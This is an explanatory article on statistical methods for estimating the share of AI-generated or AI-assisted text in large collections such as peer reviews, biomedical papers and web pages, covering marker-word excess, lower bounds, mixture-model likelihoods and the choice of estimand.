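# Estimating how much of a body of text is AI-generated when single items cannot be classified

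## What is being estimated, and how a collection can show what a single text cannot

In the study of AI writing, prevalence is the share of a collection of texts that a language model wrote or helped to write, under a stated definition. A language model, such as the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, researchers have estimated prevalence in many kinds of writing. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) covers peer reviews, scientific papers, consumer complaints, job postings and press releases. Such estimates give a figure for the whole collection without classifying any item in it.

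Such estimates are needed when someone receives text in bulk and has assumed that people wrote it. For example, a conference receives 28,000 peer reviews, or a company buys 100,000 short written judgements from human raters and plans to train a model on them. The organisers and the company need to know how much of the text a machine produced. Reading the items one by one often can't tell them, because a rater's answer may be only one sentence long, and a reviewer may have worked out every point alone and then asked a chatbot to phrase them.

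Cases like the reviewer's need two terms. Text is AI-assisted if a model drafted, edited or translated part of it, and AI-generated if a model wrote most of it.

### Limits on classifying a single text

A detector is a program that scores a text and flags it as AI if the score passes a threshold. Its sensitivity is the share of AI texts it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A common summary of performance across all thresholds is the AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

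Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived an upper limit on this number that holds for every detector. The limit depends only on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing. TV is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the set and the probability that a machine text does. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text with the same probability and 1 if they never produce the same text.

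The ceiling follows in two steps. Whatever a detector does, it flags some set of texts. Its sensitivity is the machine's probability of landing in that set and its false-positive rate is the human's, so the two can differ by at most the TV:

sensitivity ≤ false-positive rate + TV

Averaging this limit over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1, the best possible detector has an AUROC of about 0.6, which is little better than chance. Catching 90% of AI essays while accusing 1% of honest students requires a TV of at least 0.89.

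The mathematics is sound, but it describes only what happens if machine writing converges on human writing, and the evidence for this was thin. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated the TV for four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, after sorting the vocabulary into five groups to make the calculation feasible. The distance shrank as the models grew. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) restates the limit using another measure of distance and also assumes convergence. Machine writing has not yet converged on human writing in long texts that a model wrote from start to finish. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that the best detectors catch about 97% of such texts with almost no false positives. Under the inequality above, this is possible only if the TV for those texts is close to 1. The same detectors did worse when a model had put a person's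 ideas into prose. The limit on single texts therefore matters most for short items and for human drafts that a model has edited.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the ceiling but pointed out that it applies to one text at a time. Their example is a Twitter account that is either a bot or a person. An investigator can collect many posts from the account, so the relevant distance is between whole sets of posts. For n independent posts, this distance is roughly 1 − exp(−nC), where C is positive whenever the two sources differ, so it approaches 1 exponentially as n grows. The number of posts needed to reach a given AUROC grows as 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between single posts from the two sources. If that distance is ten times smaller, detection takes about a hundred times as many posts.

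They also tested this on real passages with a simple word-count classifier. The AUROC was 73% with one passage and 97% with two passages from the same source. A second passage would not normally raise the AUROC that much, and pairing passages also changes the classifier's training data, so the theorem is stronger evidence than the experiment. A survey from the same year, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), presents the two results together and notes that the impossibility result does not account for the number of texts or their length.

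The example does not answer the conference's question because it assumes that every post comes from the same source, so the investigator only has to decide which one. In a stream of reviews, some come from people and some from machines, in an unknown proportion. A mixture model estimates that proportion by treating the collection as a blend of the two sources and finding the mix that best explains the observed text.

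### A worked example with one word

The simplest mixture model uses a single marker word, which language models use more often than people do, such as "delve" or "underscore". Suppose such a word appears in 5% of human texts and 10% of machine texts. The 10% is the machine rate, and the 5% is the human baseline, the rate at which the word would appear today if nobody had used a model.

For one text, the word is weak evidence, too weak to justify accusing a reviewer. A machine-written text is twice as likely as a human-written one to contain it, so finding it doubles the odds that a machine wrote the text. If 20% of texts are machine-written, finding the word raises the probability that this one is to 33%, and not finding it lowers the probability to 19%.

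Now take 100,000 texts and count. The word turns up in 6,000 of them, or 6%. If people had written everything, it would have turned up in about 5,000. The excess, the amount by which the observed rate lies above the human baseline, is one percentage point, and machine texts must account for it. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, give the relation in general form. With a machine share of β,

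observed rate = (1 − β) × human baseline + β × machine rate

and solving for the share gives

β = (observed rate − human baseline) / (machine rate − human baseline)

The estimated machine-generated share here is (6 − 5) / (10 − 5), or 20%. The word appears in 5% of the 80,000 human texts, or 4,000, and in 10% of the 20,000 machine texts, or 2,000. Together these make the observed 6,000. Which 2,000 of the 6,000 came from a machine remains unknown, but the estimate does not require that information.

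The estimate has some random error, because another batch of 100,000 texts from the same writers would contain the word a slightly different number of times. The standard error of the observed rate is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 100,000), or about 0.075 percentage points. Dividing this by 0.05, the gap between the two rates, gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points for the share, so a 95% interval runs from about 17% to 23%.

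That calculation assumes that the texts are independent, and in a labelling pool they usually are not. If 1,000 workers each supplied 100 of the texts, and each worker either always used the word or never did, the collection would hold only 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, and the standard error would be 15 points. Real habits are less rigid, so the true standard error would lie between the figure for independent texts and 15 points. Chakraborty and colleagues found that dependence between texts also raises the number of texts needed in their setting.

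The same logic applies to practical methods, which combine many words. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied a mixture model to peer reviews and described trends across a collection that may be "too subtle to detect at the individual level". They also proved that, with high probability, the estimated share lies within a constant times 1/√n of the true share, where n is the number of texts. The constant grows as the human and machine distributions become more similar. The proof applies only when the analyst knows both distributions exactly.

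### Sampling error and baseline error

In practice the analyst never knows these rates exactly. Suppose that in the example of 100,000 texts, people now use the word in 5.5% of their texts instead of 5%, because they have read a lot of machine prose or because the topics have shifted. If the count is still 6,000, the true share is (6 − 5.5) / (10 − 5.5), or 11%. An analyst who kept the old baseline would report 20%, with an interval of 17% to 23%, well above the true share.

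Collecting more text makes this worse in a sense, because the interval narrows around the wrong number. Sampling error, the random error that comes from having a limited number of texts, shrinks with the square root of that number. Ten million texts instead of 100,000 would cut the standard error from 1.5 points to 0.15, but the estimate would stay at 20%. Baseline error, the error in the assumed human rate, doesn't shrink as the sample grows, because there is still no way to tell which of the new texts people wrote.

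Very small errors in the baseline matter when the two rates are close together, because the estimate divides by the gap between them, and a small gap magnifies any error in the numerator. In the example, a baseline that is off by a tenth of a percentage point moves the estimated share by about 1.6 points, as much as the standard error. If the machine rate were 50% instead of 10%, a true share of 20% would put the word in 14% of texts, and mistaking a baseline of 5% for 5.5% would change the estimate only from 20% to 19%. Errors in the machine rate also matter. If it is 8% rather than 10% in the first example, the observed rate of 6% implies a share of 33% instead of 20%.

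A study of 207,111 astronomy papers shows both kinds of error. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) estimate that 54% of the papers from 2025 carry a trace of model use, with a statistical uncertainty of 8 points either way. When they changed only their assumption about how human use of the marker words would have developed after 2020, the estimate rose by as much as 26 points, to about 80%. They explain that the corpus fixes the observed word rates almost exactly, but nobody can observe the baseline, which is how often astronomers would be writing words like "pivotal" today without language models. For words with only a weak excess, they add, a small error in the baseline makes it impossible to get an estimate, and more data does not help.

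Published intervals often cover sampling error alone. A narrow one from millions of documents says little about whether the baseline behind it is right.

### The choice of estimand

So far "machine text" has not been defined precisely, and without a definition its share has no meaning. An estimand is the exact quantity being estimated, such as the share of papers with any AI editing or the share of sentences written by AI. The analyst has to choose it before calculating the share, because it determines the machine rate. Suppose that the word appears in 10% of texts that a model wrote outright but in only 7% of texts that a model merely edited. The observed 6% then gives a share of (6 − 5) / (10 − 5), or 20%, if all the machine texts were generated, and (6 − 5) / (7 − 5), or 50%, if they were all edited. A machine rate measured on wholly generated samples is therefore the wrong one for estimating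 the share of "AI-assisted" texts, which include edited ones.

Even if we knew exactly who wrote what, different estimands would give very different numbers. In an invented set of 1,000 reviews from this year, each 20 sentences long, people wrote 400 without a model, a model rewrote two sentences in each of 500, and a model wrote 18 sentences in each of the remaining 100. These reviews join an archive of 9,000 older ones that people wrote without a model.

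| Estimand | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with any AI editing | New reviews in which a model wrote or rewrote at least one sentence | 60% |
| Share of sentences | Sentences in the new reviews that a model wrote or rewrote | 14% |
| Documents mainly written by AI | New reviews in which a model wrote more than half the sentences | 10% |
| Share of everything stored | Reviews in the whole archive, old and new, with any AI editing | 6% |

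All four figures are correct. A journalist could honestly report any of them as the AI share of the reviews, even though the highest is ten times the lowest.

The astronomy figure of 54% measures "any AI editing". Saad and Ting describe it as the fraction of papers written with some help from a model, even if the author only used the model to fix the grammar in one section. The figure excludes help with code or ideas and edits that left no trace in the vocabulary, so they regard it as a lower bound.

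Liang and colleagues used the sentence as their unit. They estimated that ChatGPT had substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference, not counting spelling and grammar fixes. The conference reviews they collected average about 26 sentences, so 10.6% comes to fewer than three sentences per review. The estimate would be about the same if every reviewer had a model rewrite two or three sentences or if about one reviewer in nine submitted a review written entirely by a model, so it does not show that AI wrote a tenth of the reviews. Liang and colleagues state that they do not believe many reviewers generated whole reviews, and Liang's dissertation gives this as the reason for measuring sentences rather than documents. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) likewise uses the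 share of AI-generated sentences for research papers.

The figures of 10.6% for reviewers and 54% for astronomers also don't show that AI use is five times as common among astronomers. They come from different years, use different units, and differ in how much help counts, since only one includes grammar correction.

Anyone making an estimate must also decide where to draw the line between documents that a model mainly wrote and those that it only edited. Desai and colleagues treat a document's prose as AI when its estimated AI share reaches one half. However, their benchmarks for the category of human ideas in AI prose include any human text that has passed through a model, even a set in which the edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text AI-assisted only after the editing passes a threshold. Because the two definitions put different labels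 on the same lightly edited document, Desai and colleagues declined to score Pangram on those documents.

The length of the unit also affects the estimate. For biomedical papers from December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of model help in 89% of full papers but in only 40% of random 255-word passages from the same papers, using the same method. Full papers have a median length of about 5,000 words, and a paper counts as assisted if its authors used a model anywhere in it, though most of its passages may be untouched. Part of the difference probably comes from the measurement, since a model has fewer chances to use a marker word in a short passage. The figure for papers is more relevant to how many authors use models, while the figure for passages is closer to how much of the text a model has altered, although it still counts a passage as assisted when a model changed only part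 of it.

The last distinction in the table, between new items and everything stored, is easy to overlook because both figures can be called "the AI share of the web". Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of the pages a web crawler could collect in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. That share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. They contrast this with work by the firm Graphite on newly published English-language articles, where the AI share rose steeply and then stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026.

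The AI share of new articles can stay level while the AI share of stored pages rises. If 20% of stored pages and 50% of new pages are AI text, adding a quarter as many pages again raises the stored share to 26%. As long as the share among new pages stays at 50%, the stored share will keep rising toward it. The two studies also cover different languages and kinds of page and use different detectors, so their figures do not isolate this effect. A developer who trains a model on the whole crawl needs the stored share, but a website that screens this week's submissions would badly underestimate how much of them is AI text if it used that figure.

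## Counting the excess of words that language models favour

The worked example with one marker word needed two reference rates, the human baseline and the machine rate. The machine rate is hard to find because it depends on which models the writers used, how they prompted them and how much of the output they kept. The excess-word method doesn't need the machine rate, only the collection and some older texts of the same kind. However, it gives only a floor, or minimum, for prevalence, and turning that floor into an estimate takes a further assumption.

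*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from studies of excess mortality, which compare the deaths during a pandemic with the number that earlier years would predict. The paper applies the same comparison to word frequencies in 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers.

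### The procedure

The analyst begins by choosing marker words. Kobak and colleagues took the 26,657 words that appeared in more than one abstract in 10,000 in both 2023 and 2024, and looked for those whose frequency had risen far above its earlier trend. Some rare words stood out by the ratio of actual to expected frequency, such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. Common words stood out by the difference between the two frequencies. The share of abstracts containing "potential", for example, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. In 2024, 454 words passed the thresholds, compared with 190 in 2021, when COVID-19 was bringing new vocabulary into the literature.

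A word can also become more common because researchers have a new subject, as "Zika" did in 2017, when it appeared 40 times as often as expected. Kobak and colleagues therefore sorted the excess words by hand into content words and style words, without looking at the year each word had become more common. Almost all the excess words from the pandemic years were content words, whereas almost all those from 2024 were style words. They used the 379 style words from 2024, two thirds of them verbs, as markers.

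The next step is to measure the share of documents that contain the marker at least once. Repeats within a document are ignored because AI-assisted papers repeat marker words. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, found that the share of full papers using "underscore" six or more times rose more than a hundredfold between 2022 and 2025. A rate per 10,000 words would mix up how many papers use a word with how often each paper uses it. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, measured this kind of rate in the abstracts of engineering articles. The 31 marker words appeared 82% more often than their earlier trend implied, while four equally formal control words fell by 16%. The writing clearly changed, but the 82% can't be converted into a share of articles, and Cokyasar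 does not try to do so.

The analyst then extends the trend from before 2023 to get the human baseline. Kobak and colleagues assumed that each word's change in frequency from 2021 to 2022 would continue for two more years. If a word's frequency had been falling, they assumed it would stay level, which raises the expected frequency and lowers the estimated excess. Other studies fit a straight line to a longer period. Either way, the baseline is a projection, and it will be wrong if people have since changed their own use of the words.

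Subtracting the baseline from the observed share gives the excess.

### Two floors from one equation

Let q be the observed share of documents with the marker, p_human the human baseline, p_LLM the machine rate and β the share of documents that a model helped to write. As in the one-word example,

q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_LLM

Moving the baseline to the left gives

q − p_human = β × (p_LLM − p_human)

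The bracket on the right is the difference between two shares, so it can't be larger than 1. The excess on the left is therefore β multiplied by something no greater than 1, and β must be at least as large as the excess:

β ≥ q − p_human

A better floor comes from noticing that the bracket can't even reach 1 unless people never use the word. Since p_LLM is at most 1, the bracket is at most 1 − p_human, and dividing by that gives

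β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

Holzwarth and colleagues apply this calculation to the word "these" in the abstracts of biomedical papers from December 2025. Half of the abstracts contained it, while the trend from earlier years predicted 33%. The excess is 17 percentage points, so a language model helped with at least 17% of the abstracts. Dividing 17 by 67, the percentage of abstracts predicted not to contain the word, raises the lower bound to 25%.

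The division makes sense because a model can only add "these" to an abstract that would otherwise have lacked it. Of every 100 abstracts, 67 would have lacked the word and 17 of those gained it, so a model must have worked on at least a quarter of the 67. Applying that fraction to all abstracts assumes that authors who would have written "these" anyway used models as often as the rest, an assumption the simple excess of 17% does not require.

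Both floors are low when many assisted texts lack the chosen word. An analyst can raise them by counting the documents that contain at least one word from a set. The equation stays the same, with q and the two rates now referring to the whole set. The words need not occur independently.

### From 1% to 57% of papers

The first lower bound for science as a whole was just over 1% of the papers published in 2023. Gray (2024), in *ChatGPT "contamination"*, searched Dimensions, a database that covers all fields and holds the full text of about three quarters of its articles. Liang and colleagues had published lists of adjectives and adverbs that became unusually frequent in peer reviews, and Gray picked ten whose use in papers had jumped in 2023. The share of papers with at least one of the ten had never grown by much more than 5% in a year. Allowing for 5% growth, Gray expected about 667,000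 such papers in 2023 and found 752,000, a surplus equal to 1.6% of the year's papers. Counting only papers with two or more of the words, and allowing for 11% growth, gave a surplus of 60,500 papers, or 1.15%.

A year later, Kobak and colleagues estimated that language models had helped write at least 13.5% of 2024 PubMed abstracts, which implies at least 200,000 papers a year. The estimate is the average excess from two sets of marker words. A set of 291 rare words, each found in fewer than 2% of abstracts, had an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a set of ten common words, such as "across", "crucial" and "insights", had an excess of 13.4. The sets share no words, so their agreement is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that the baseline is right, because both excesses were measured against the same short projection from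 2021 and 2022.

The rise from about 1% to 13.5% doesn't measure growth in use over one year. The two figures cover different fields, and Gray's ten words could catch only part of the assisted papers. Publishing is also slow, so many papers dated 2023 were finished before ChatGPT existed.

Analysts who choose words because their use rose may pick some that rose by chance and count that rise as excess. This hardly matters with more than a million abstracts a year, but it can in a smaller collection. The remedy described in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) is to choose the words on one half of the journals and measure the excess on the other half. Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, worked with 149,452 abstracts over 25 years. They tuned their word sets to give the largest difference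 between 2022 and each later year, and arrived at 15.3% for 2024 and 26.9% for 2025. For these sets they subtracted the 2022 share without extending the earlier trend, although they note that many of the words were already becoming more common. Part of each figure may therefore be ordinary drift, so neither is strictly a lower bound.

Words that language models favour have more chances to appear in a full paper than in an abstract. Kousha and Thelwall found "underscore" or a variant of it in 3.6% of the 2022 papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of full biomedical texts, and in about 20% of the 2024 papers. This rise of about 16 percentage points for one word is larger than the excess that Kobak and colleagues found in abstracts using a set of 291 words.

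Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, searched Dimensions again with new marker words. Some of the best-known markers had become unreliable because authors had learned to avoid them; "delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, according to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026). Gray used only words that showed no such drop and counted papers containing at least two of eight, including "additionally", "crucial" and "pivotal". The number of such papers had previously risen by at most 11.5% in a year. Two more years of growth at that rate would have produced 849,000 in 2024, but Gray found 1.58 million. The excess was 12.2% of all papers that year.

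Dimensions might have added more searchable full text, which would raise the counts for all words, so Gray used colour words as a control. Papers with two of the words "red", "blue" and "yellow" showed no surplus. When Gray searched for pairs of markers in titles and abstracts alone, the surplus was only 1.4%, since abstracts are short and seldom contain two markers.

The 12.2% is a simple excess, so by the first inequality it is a floor, though Gray reads it as support for an overall estimate of about 10% or slightly more. About 14% of papers would have contained a pair of the markers anyway, and dividing by the remaining 86% raises the floor to about 14%. Gray also allowed for the fastest growth seen in any earlier year, which lowers the figure further.

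The next large study, Siler's *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026), gave a much higher estimate. Siler scored 7.3 million full texts from four publishers on how densely they used 228 marker words. By this measure, 12% of articles showed the influence of a language model in 2023 and 57% in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues explain that the method compares the distribution of scores before and after 2022 and infers prevalence from how little the two overlap. This uses more information than counting whether each paper contains a marker word, because thirty marker words in a paper are treated as stronger evidence than one.

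The overlap method still underestimates the true share. Some people have always used "crucial" and "notably" often, and some assisted papers contain few marker words, so the scores of human and assisted papers overlap. The part of the new distribution that lies outside the old one equals the assisted share multiplied by the total variation distance between human and assisted scores. That distance is 1 only if no assisted paper scores like a human one. If it were 0.8, an estimate of 57% would correspond to a true share of 71%.

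### Turning the floor into an estimate

Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 13.5% figure, tried to estimate the true share rather than a lower bound. They used 1,194,287 English-language papers from PubMed Central, published between 2017 and 2025, and kept the earlier list of 379 marker words. They fitted a straight line to the data from 2018 to 2022 as the baseline.

Their method is easiest to follow by looking at the papers that contain no markers at all. The higher floor can be rewritten as

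1 − (1 − q) / (1 − p_human)

where 1 − q is the share of papers without any marker from the set and 1 − p_human is the share that would have had none if nobody had used a model. Suppose that 20% of papers would have been free of markers and only 5% are. Three quarters of the expected marker-free papers have disappeared. If every assisted paper contains at least one marker, the ones that are left must all be unassisted, and the assisted share is 75%.

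So the word set has to be large enough to catch nearly every assisted paper. For each of 19 frequency thresholds, Holzwarth and colleagues formed a set of all the markers below it. A low threshold includes only rare words, which many assisted papers lack. The 200 rarest markers gave a floor of 11% for abstracts in December 2025, less than half the floor given by "these" alone. With a high threshold, almost every human paper also contains a marker, so the calculation depends on the few papers that contain none. Holzwarth and colleagues discarded any threshold whose standard error was above 2.5 percentage points and took the highest floor among the rest.

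The highest floor usually came from a set of words that nearly every paper matched. Holzwarth and colleagues reason that the machine rate for such a set must be close to 100%, which makes the floor about equal to the true share, so they report the floor as an estimate of that share.

This step is reasonable, but it requires the share of assisted papers without markers to be small compared with the share of human papers without markers. A machine rate near 100% does not guarantee this. The floor falls short of the true share by a fraction equal to (1 − p_LLM) / (1 − p_human). If 2% of assisted papers and 10% of human papers have no marker, the machine rate is 98%, but the floor is still a fifth too low. Whether the condition holds depends on how authors use the model. Someone who asks it only to correct the grammar may get back a text with no new markers, and the method would then treat that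 paper like an unassisted one. The study of Korean abstracts makes the same general point, that a floor becomes an estimate only under an assumption about how authors produced the assisted texts.

Holzwarth and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data with 100,000 texts and 500 marker words. Each word had its own rate in human text, about 4% on average, and a rate in machine text 1.5 to 6 times as high. The procedure recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points at every level from 0 to 100%. This shows that searching over thresholds and keeping the highest lower bound doesn't by itself inflate the estimate much.

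However, the simulation made estimation easier than it would be on real papers in two ways. First, it treated the human baseline as known, measuring it on simulated human texts with exactly the same word rates, so it could not reveal an error in the projection from 2018 to 2022. Second, every assisted text used every marker at the full machine rate, independently of the other markers. Under those conditions, only about one assisted text in a thousand would fail to match a set of markers that 85% of human texts match. Lightly edited papers are probably harder to detect.

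### Why the figure for 2024 more than doubled

The new method gives 31% for 2024 abstracts, while the old method gave a lower bound of 13.5%. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the old method's use of the simple excess. Comparing a small set of markers with a large one, in a hypothetical case where a model helped with exactly 31% of abstracts, shows how large this effect can be.

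| Marker set | Human abstracts with a marker | Assisted abstracts with a marker | All abstracts with a marker | Simple excess | Higher floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 74% | 43.6% | 13.6 points | 19% |
| Large | 80% | 99% | 85.9% | 5.9 points | 29% |

An analyst who looks only at the simple excess will choose the small set and report 13.6%. The large set has a smaller excess because people already use at least one of its words in most abstracts, so models can add little. Dividing that excess by the share of abstracts that would otherwise contain none of its words, 20%, gives a floor close to the true 31%, which makes the large set the better choice. The old and new figures are therefore compatible. Kobak and colleagues had suggested that true use might be nearer to the highest floors they found in particular fields and countries, which were above 30%.

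Some of the difference between 13.5% and 31% may come from the two studies' methods. The first covered everything in PubMed with an English abstract, while the second covered only open-access papers with the standard sections of a research article. They also projected the baseline differently.

### The results by section and country

The estimated share of full papers with any AI editing anywhere in their main sections rose from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025 as a whole. For December 2025 alone, it was 89%.

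Longer texts give higher estimates, so Holzwarth and colleagues compared the sections both whole and in random 255-word extracts, about the length of an abstract.

| Part of the paper, December 2025 | Whole part | 255-word extract |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |

In extracts of equal length, signs of language model use are about twice as common in the discussion as in the methods. This fits the fact that a discussion is mostly argument, while a methods section is often a list of materials and settings that an author can adapt from an earlier paper. The drop in these signs from whole section to extract is also largest in the methods, which suggests that authors use a model on only some passages there.

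The estimate is far lower if it counts only papers with passages that a model appears to have written. Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) reports that Richard She ran the detector Pangram on thousands of biomedical papers, and that it classified at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of those from 2025. The estimate of 77% for the same year also includes papers in which a model only polished the English. The two studies also differ in method and in their choice of papers, but most of the gap is probably because they measure different things.

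The results by country show a weakness in the estimator. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that language-model use in papers from 2025 ranged from 28% in the United Kingdom to 85% in South Korea. Their estimate was 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for other countries. The two groups already differed in 2022, before ChatGPT, when 92% of papers from the English-speaking countries and 79% of papers from the others contained at least one of the markers used for this comparison.

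This breaks the assumption behind the higher floor, that people who would have used the markers anyway are just as likely to use a model. In an extreme case, half of a collection comes from authors who would use a marker in 90% of their papers and never use a model. The other half comes from authors who would use one in 70% of their papers but now always use a model, which always adds a marker. The share of papers with a marker rises from 80% to 95%, so the formula gives an estimate of 15/20, or 75%, when the true share is 50%.

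The formula gives more weight to groups whose papers would often have lacked a marker, and in biomedicine those groups use models most. The published figures suggest a moderate effect. With one fixed set of markers, the estimate for all papers together was 68%, but averaging the two country groups by their number of papers gives about 61%. The comparison is rough, because the paper counts cover 2017 to 2025 and a fifth of the papers list no country. Calculating the share separately for each group and then averaging would reduce the problem but not remove it, because authors within a country differ too. Light editing that leaves no markers lowers the estimate and this weighting raises it, so the 89% could be too high or too low even if the baseline is right.

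Holzwarth and colleagues find some reassurance in surveys. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents said they used language models for help with writing, close to the estimate of 77% for papers from that year. This is only loose support, because the estimate is a share of papers rather than of researchers, and a paper with six authors counts even if only one of them used a model.

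## Fitting a mixture of human and machine reference texts

Estimating the share itself, and not just a lower bound, requires knowing how often words occur in machine-written text. In their study of peer reviews, Liang and colleagues took reviews that predate ChatGPT, had a model write reviews from the same instructions, and measured how often each word occurred in each set.

### From word rates to a share

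The human set contained about 40,000 reviews from the ICLR conferences of 2018 to 2022. For the machine set, Liang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the text of a paper and the headings of a review form, and asked it for a review. Because GPT-4 had the same task as the reviewers, the two sets cover similar subject matter, so most of the remaining difference in vocabulary comes from whether a person or GPT-4 wrote the review.

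They used only adjectives, which gave more stable estimates than adverbs, verbs or nouns. They removed technical terms by deleting the keywords that authors had listed for their papers. For each remaining adjective t, they recorded p(t), the share of human sentences that contain it, and q(t), the share of machine sentences that contain it.

The next step is to find how probable a whole sentence x is under each source. Counting can't settle this, since hardly any sentence occurs twice, so the method multiplies the rates of the separate adjectives:

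P(x) = ∏_{t in x} p(t) × ∏_{t not in x} (1 − p(t))

The first product runs over the adjectives in the sentence, and the second runs over the listed adjectives that are missing from it. Q(x), the probability under the machine source, has the same form with q(t) in place of p(t). Multiplying the probabilities assumes that adjectives occur independently within each source, which is not quite true of real prose.

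If a share β of the sentences came from a model, a sentence picked at random has probability (1 − β)P(x) + βQ(x). The log-likelihood of the whole collection adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

log L(β) = Σ log[(1 − β)P(xᵢ) + βQ(xᵢ)]

The estimate is the β between 0 and 1 that maximizes this sum, which is the share that makes the observed sentences most probable. If the list contains only one word, the estimate matches the one from the earlier one-word formula.

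### An example with two adjectives

Suppose the list has two adjectives. "Intricate" appears in 10% of human sentences and 40% of machine sentences, while "clear" appears in 30% of human sentences and 10% of machine sentences. These rates are far higher than real ones, to keep the numbers readable.

| Adjectives in the sentence | P, if a person wrote it | Q, if a model wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
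| Only "intricate" | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| Only "clear" | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Both | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |

Of the five sentences in the collection, three contain neither adjective, one contains only "intricate" and one contains only "clear". For each possible share, the analyst mixes the two columns and multiplies the results for the five sentences.

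| Machine share | Neither | Only "intricate" | Only "clear" | Likelihood of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.630 | 0.070 | 0.270 | 0.0047 |
| 20% | 0.612 | 0.128 | 0.228 | 0.0067 |
| 40% | 0.594 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.0073 |
| 60% | 0.576 | 0.244 | 0.144 | 0.0067 |
| 80% | 0.558 | 0.302 | 0.102 | 0.0054 |
| 100% | 0.540 | 0.360 | 0.060 | 0.0034 |

The likelihood peaks at an AI-generated share of about 39%. "Intricate" alone gives 33% and "clear" alone gives 50%. The joint estimate is closer to 33% because "intricate" separates the two sources better. "Clear", which people use more than machines do, still contributes to the estimate, although an excess count would normally leave it out.

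Five sentences give almost no evidence about the share, since the likelihood at a share of zero is still about two thirds of its maximum. With 5,000 independent sentences in the same proportions, the likelihood would still peak at 39%, and the 95% interval would run from about 36% to 43%.

### Tests on known mixtures

Liang and colleagues tested the method on collections with a known share of machine text. They made these by mixing machine reviews with human ones from three conferences that finished reviewing before ChatGPT was released: ICLR 2023, NeurIPS 2022 (also a machine-learning conference) and CoRL 2022 (a robotics conference). The reference rates came only from earlier ICLR reviews. For comparison, they trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, on the same reference texts and counted the sentences it flagged.

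| Test collection and method | True share 0% | True share 10% | True share 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023, mixture | 1.6% | 10.5% | 23.3% |
| NeurIPS 2022, mixture | 1.8% | 11.0% | 24.1% |
| CoRL 2022, mixture | 2.4% | 10.9% | 23.2% |
| ICLR 2023, BERT count | 1.1% | 8.0% | 18.8% |
| NeurIPS 2022, BERT count | 1.1% | 6.1% | 13.8% |

Liang and colleagues report that the mixture model's largest error was 1.8 points on ICLR and 2.4 points on the other conferences, compared with 6.2 and 11.2 points for the BERT count. The comparison somewhat favors the mixture model because the BERT figure is a raw count of flags, not corrected for sentences the classifier missed or wrongly flagged. Ready-made detectors did much worse. One flagged over 99% of the sentences whatever the true share, and another flagged about 0.2%.

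The mixture estimates for wholly human collections are close to 2% rather than zero. The assumption of independence is a likely cause. Reviewers who write one word of praise often add a second, so some human sentences contain clusters of adjectives to which P(x) assigns far too low a probability, and the fit then attributes those sentences to a model. Random error doesn't explain the estimates, since the interval around the 1.6% for ICLR is only 0.1 points either way. Slow change in reviewers' vocabulary is not an obvious cause either, because NeurIPS reviews from 2019 to 2022 gave between 1.4% and 1.9% with no steady rise.

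Subtracting 2 points from every result would correct the estimate for a collection with almost no machine text, but it would make high estimates worse, because estimates are already too low when the true share is 25%.

### What counts as machine text

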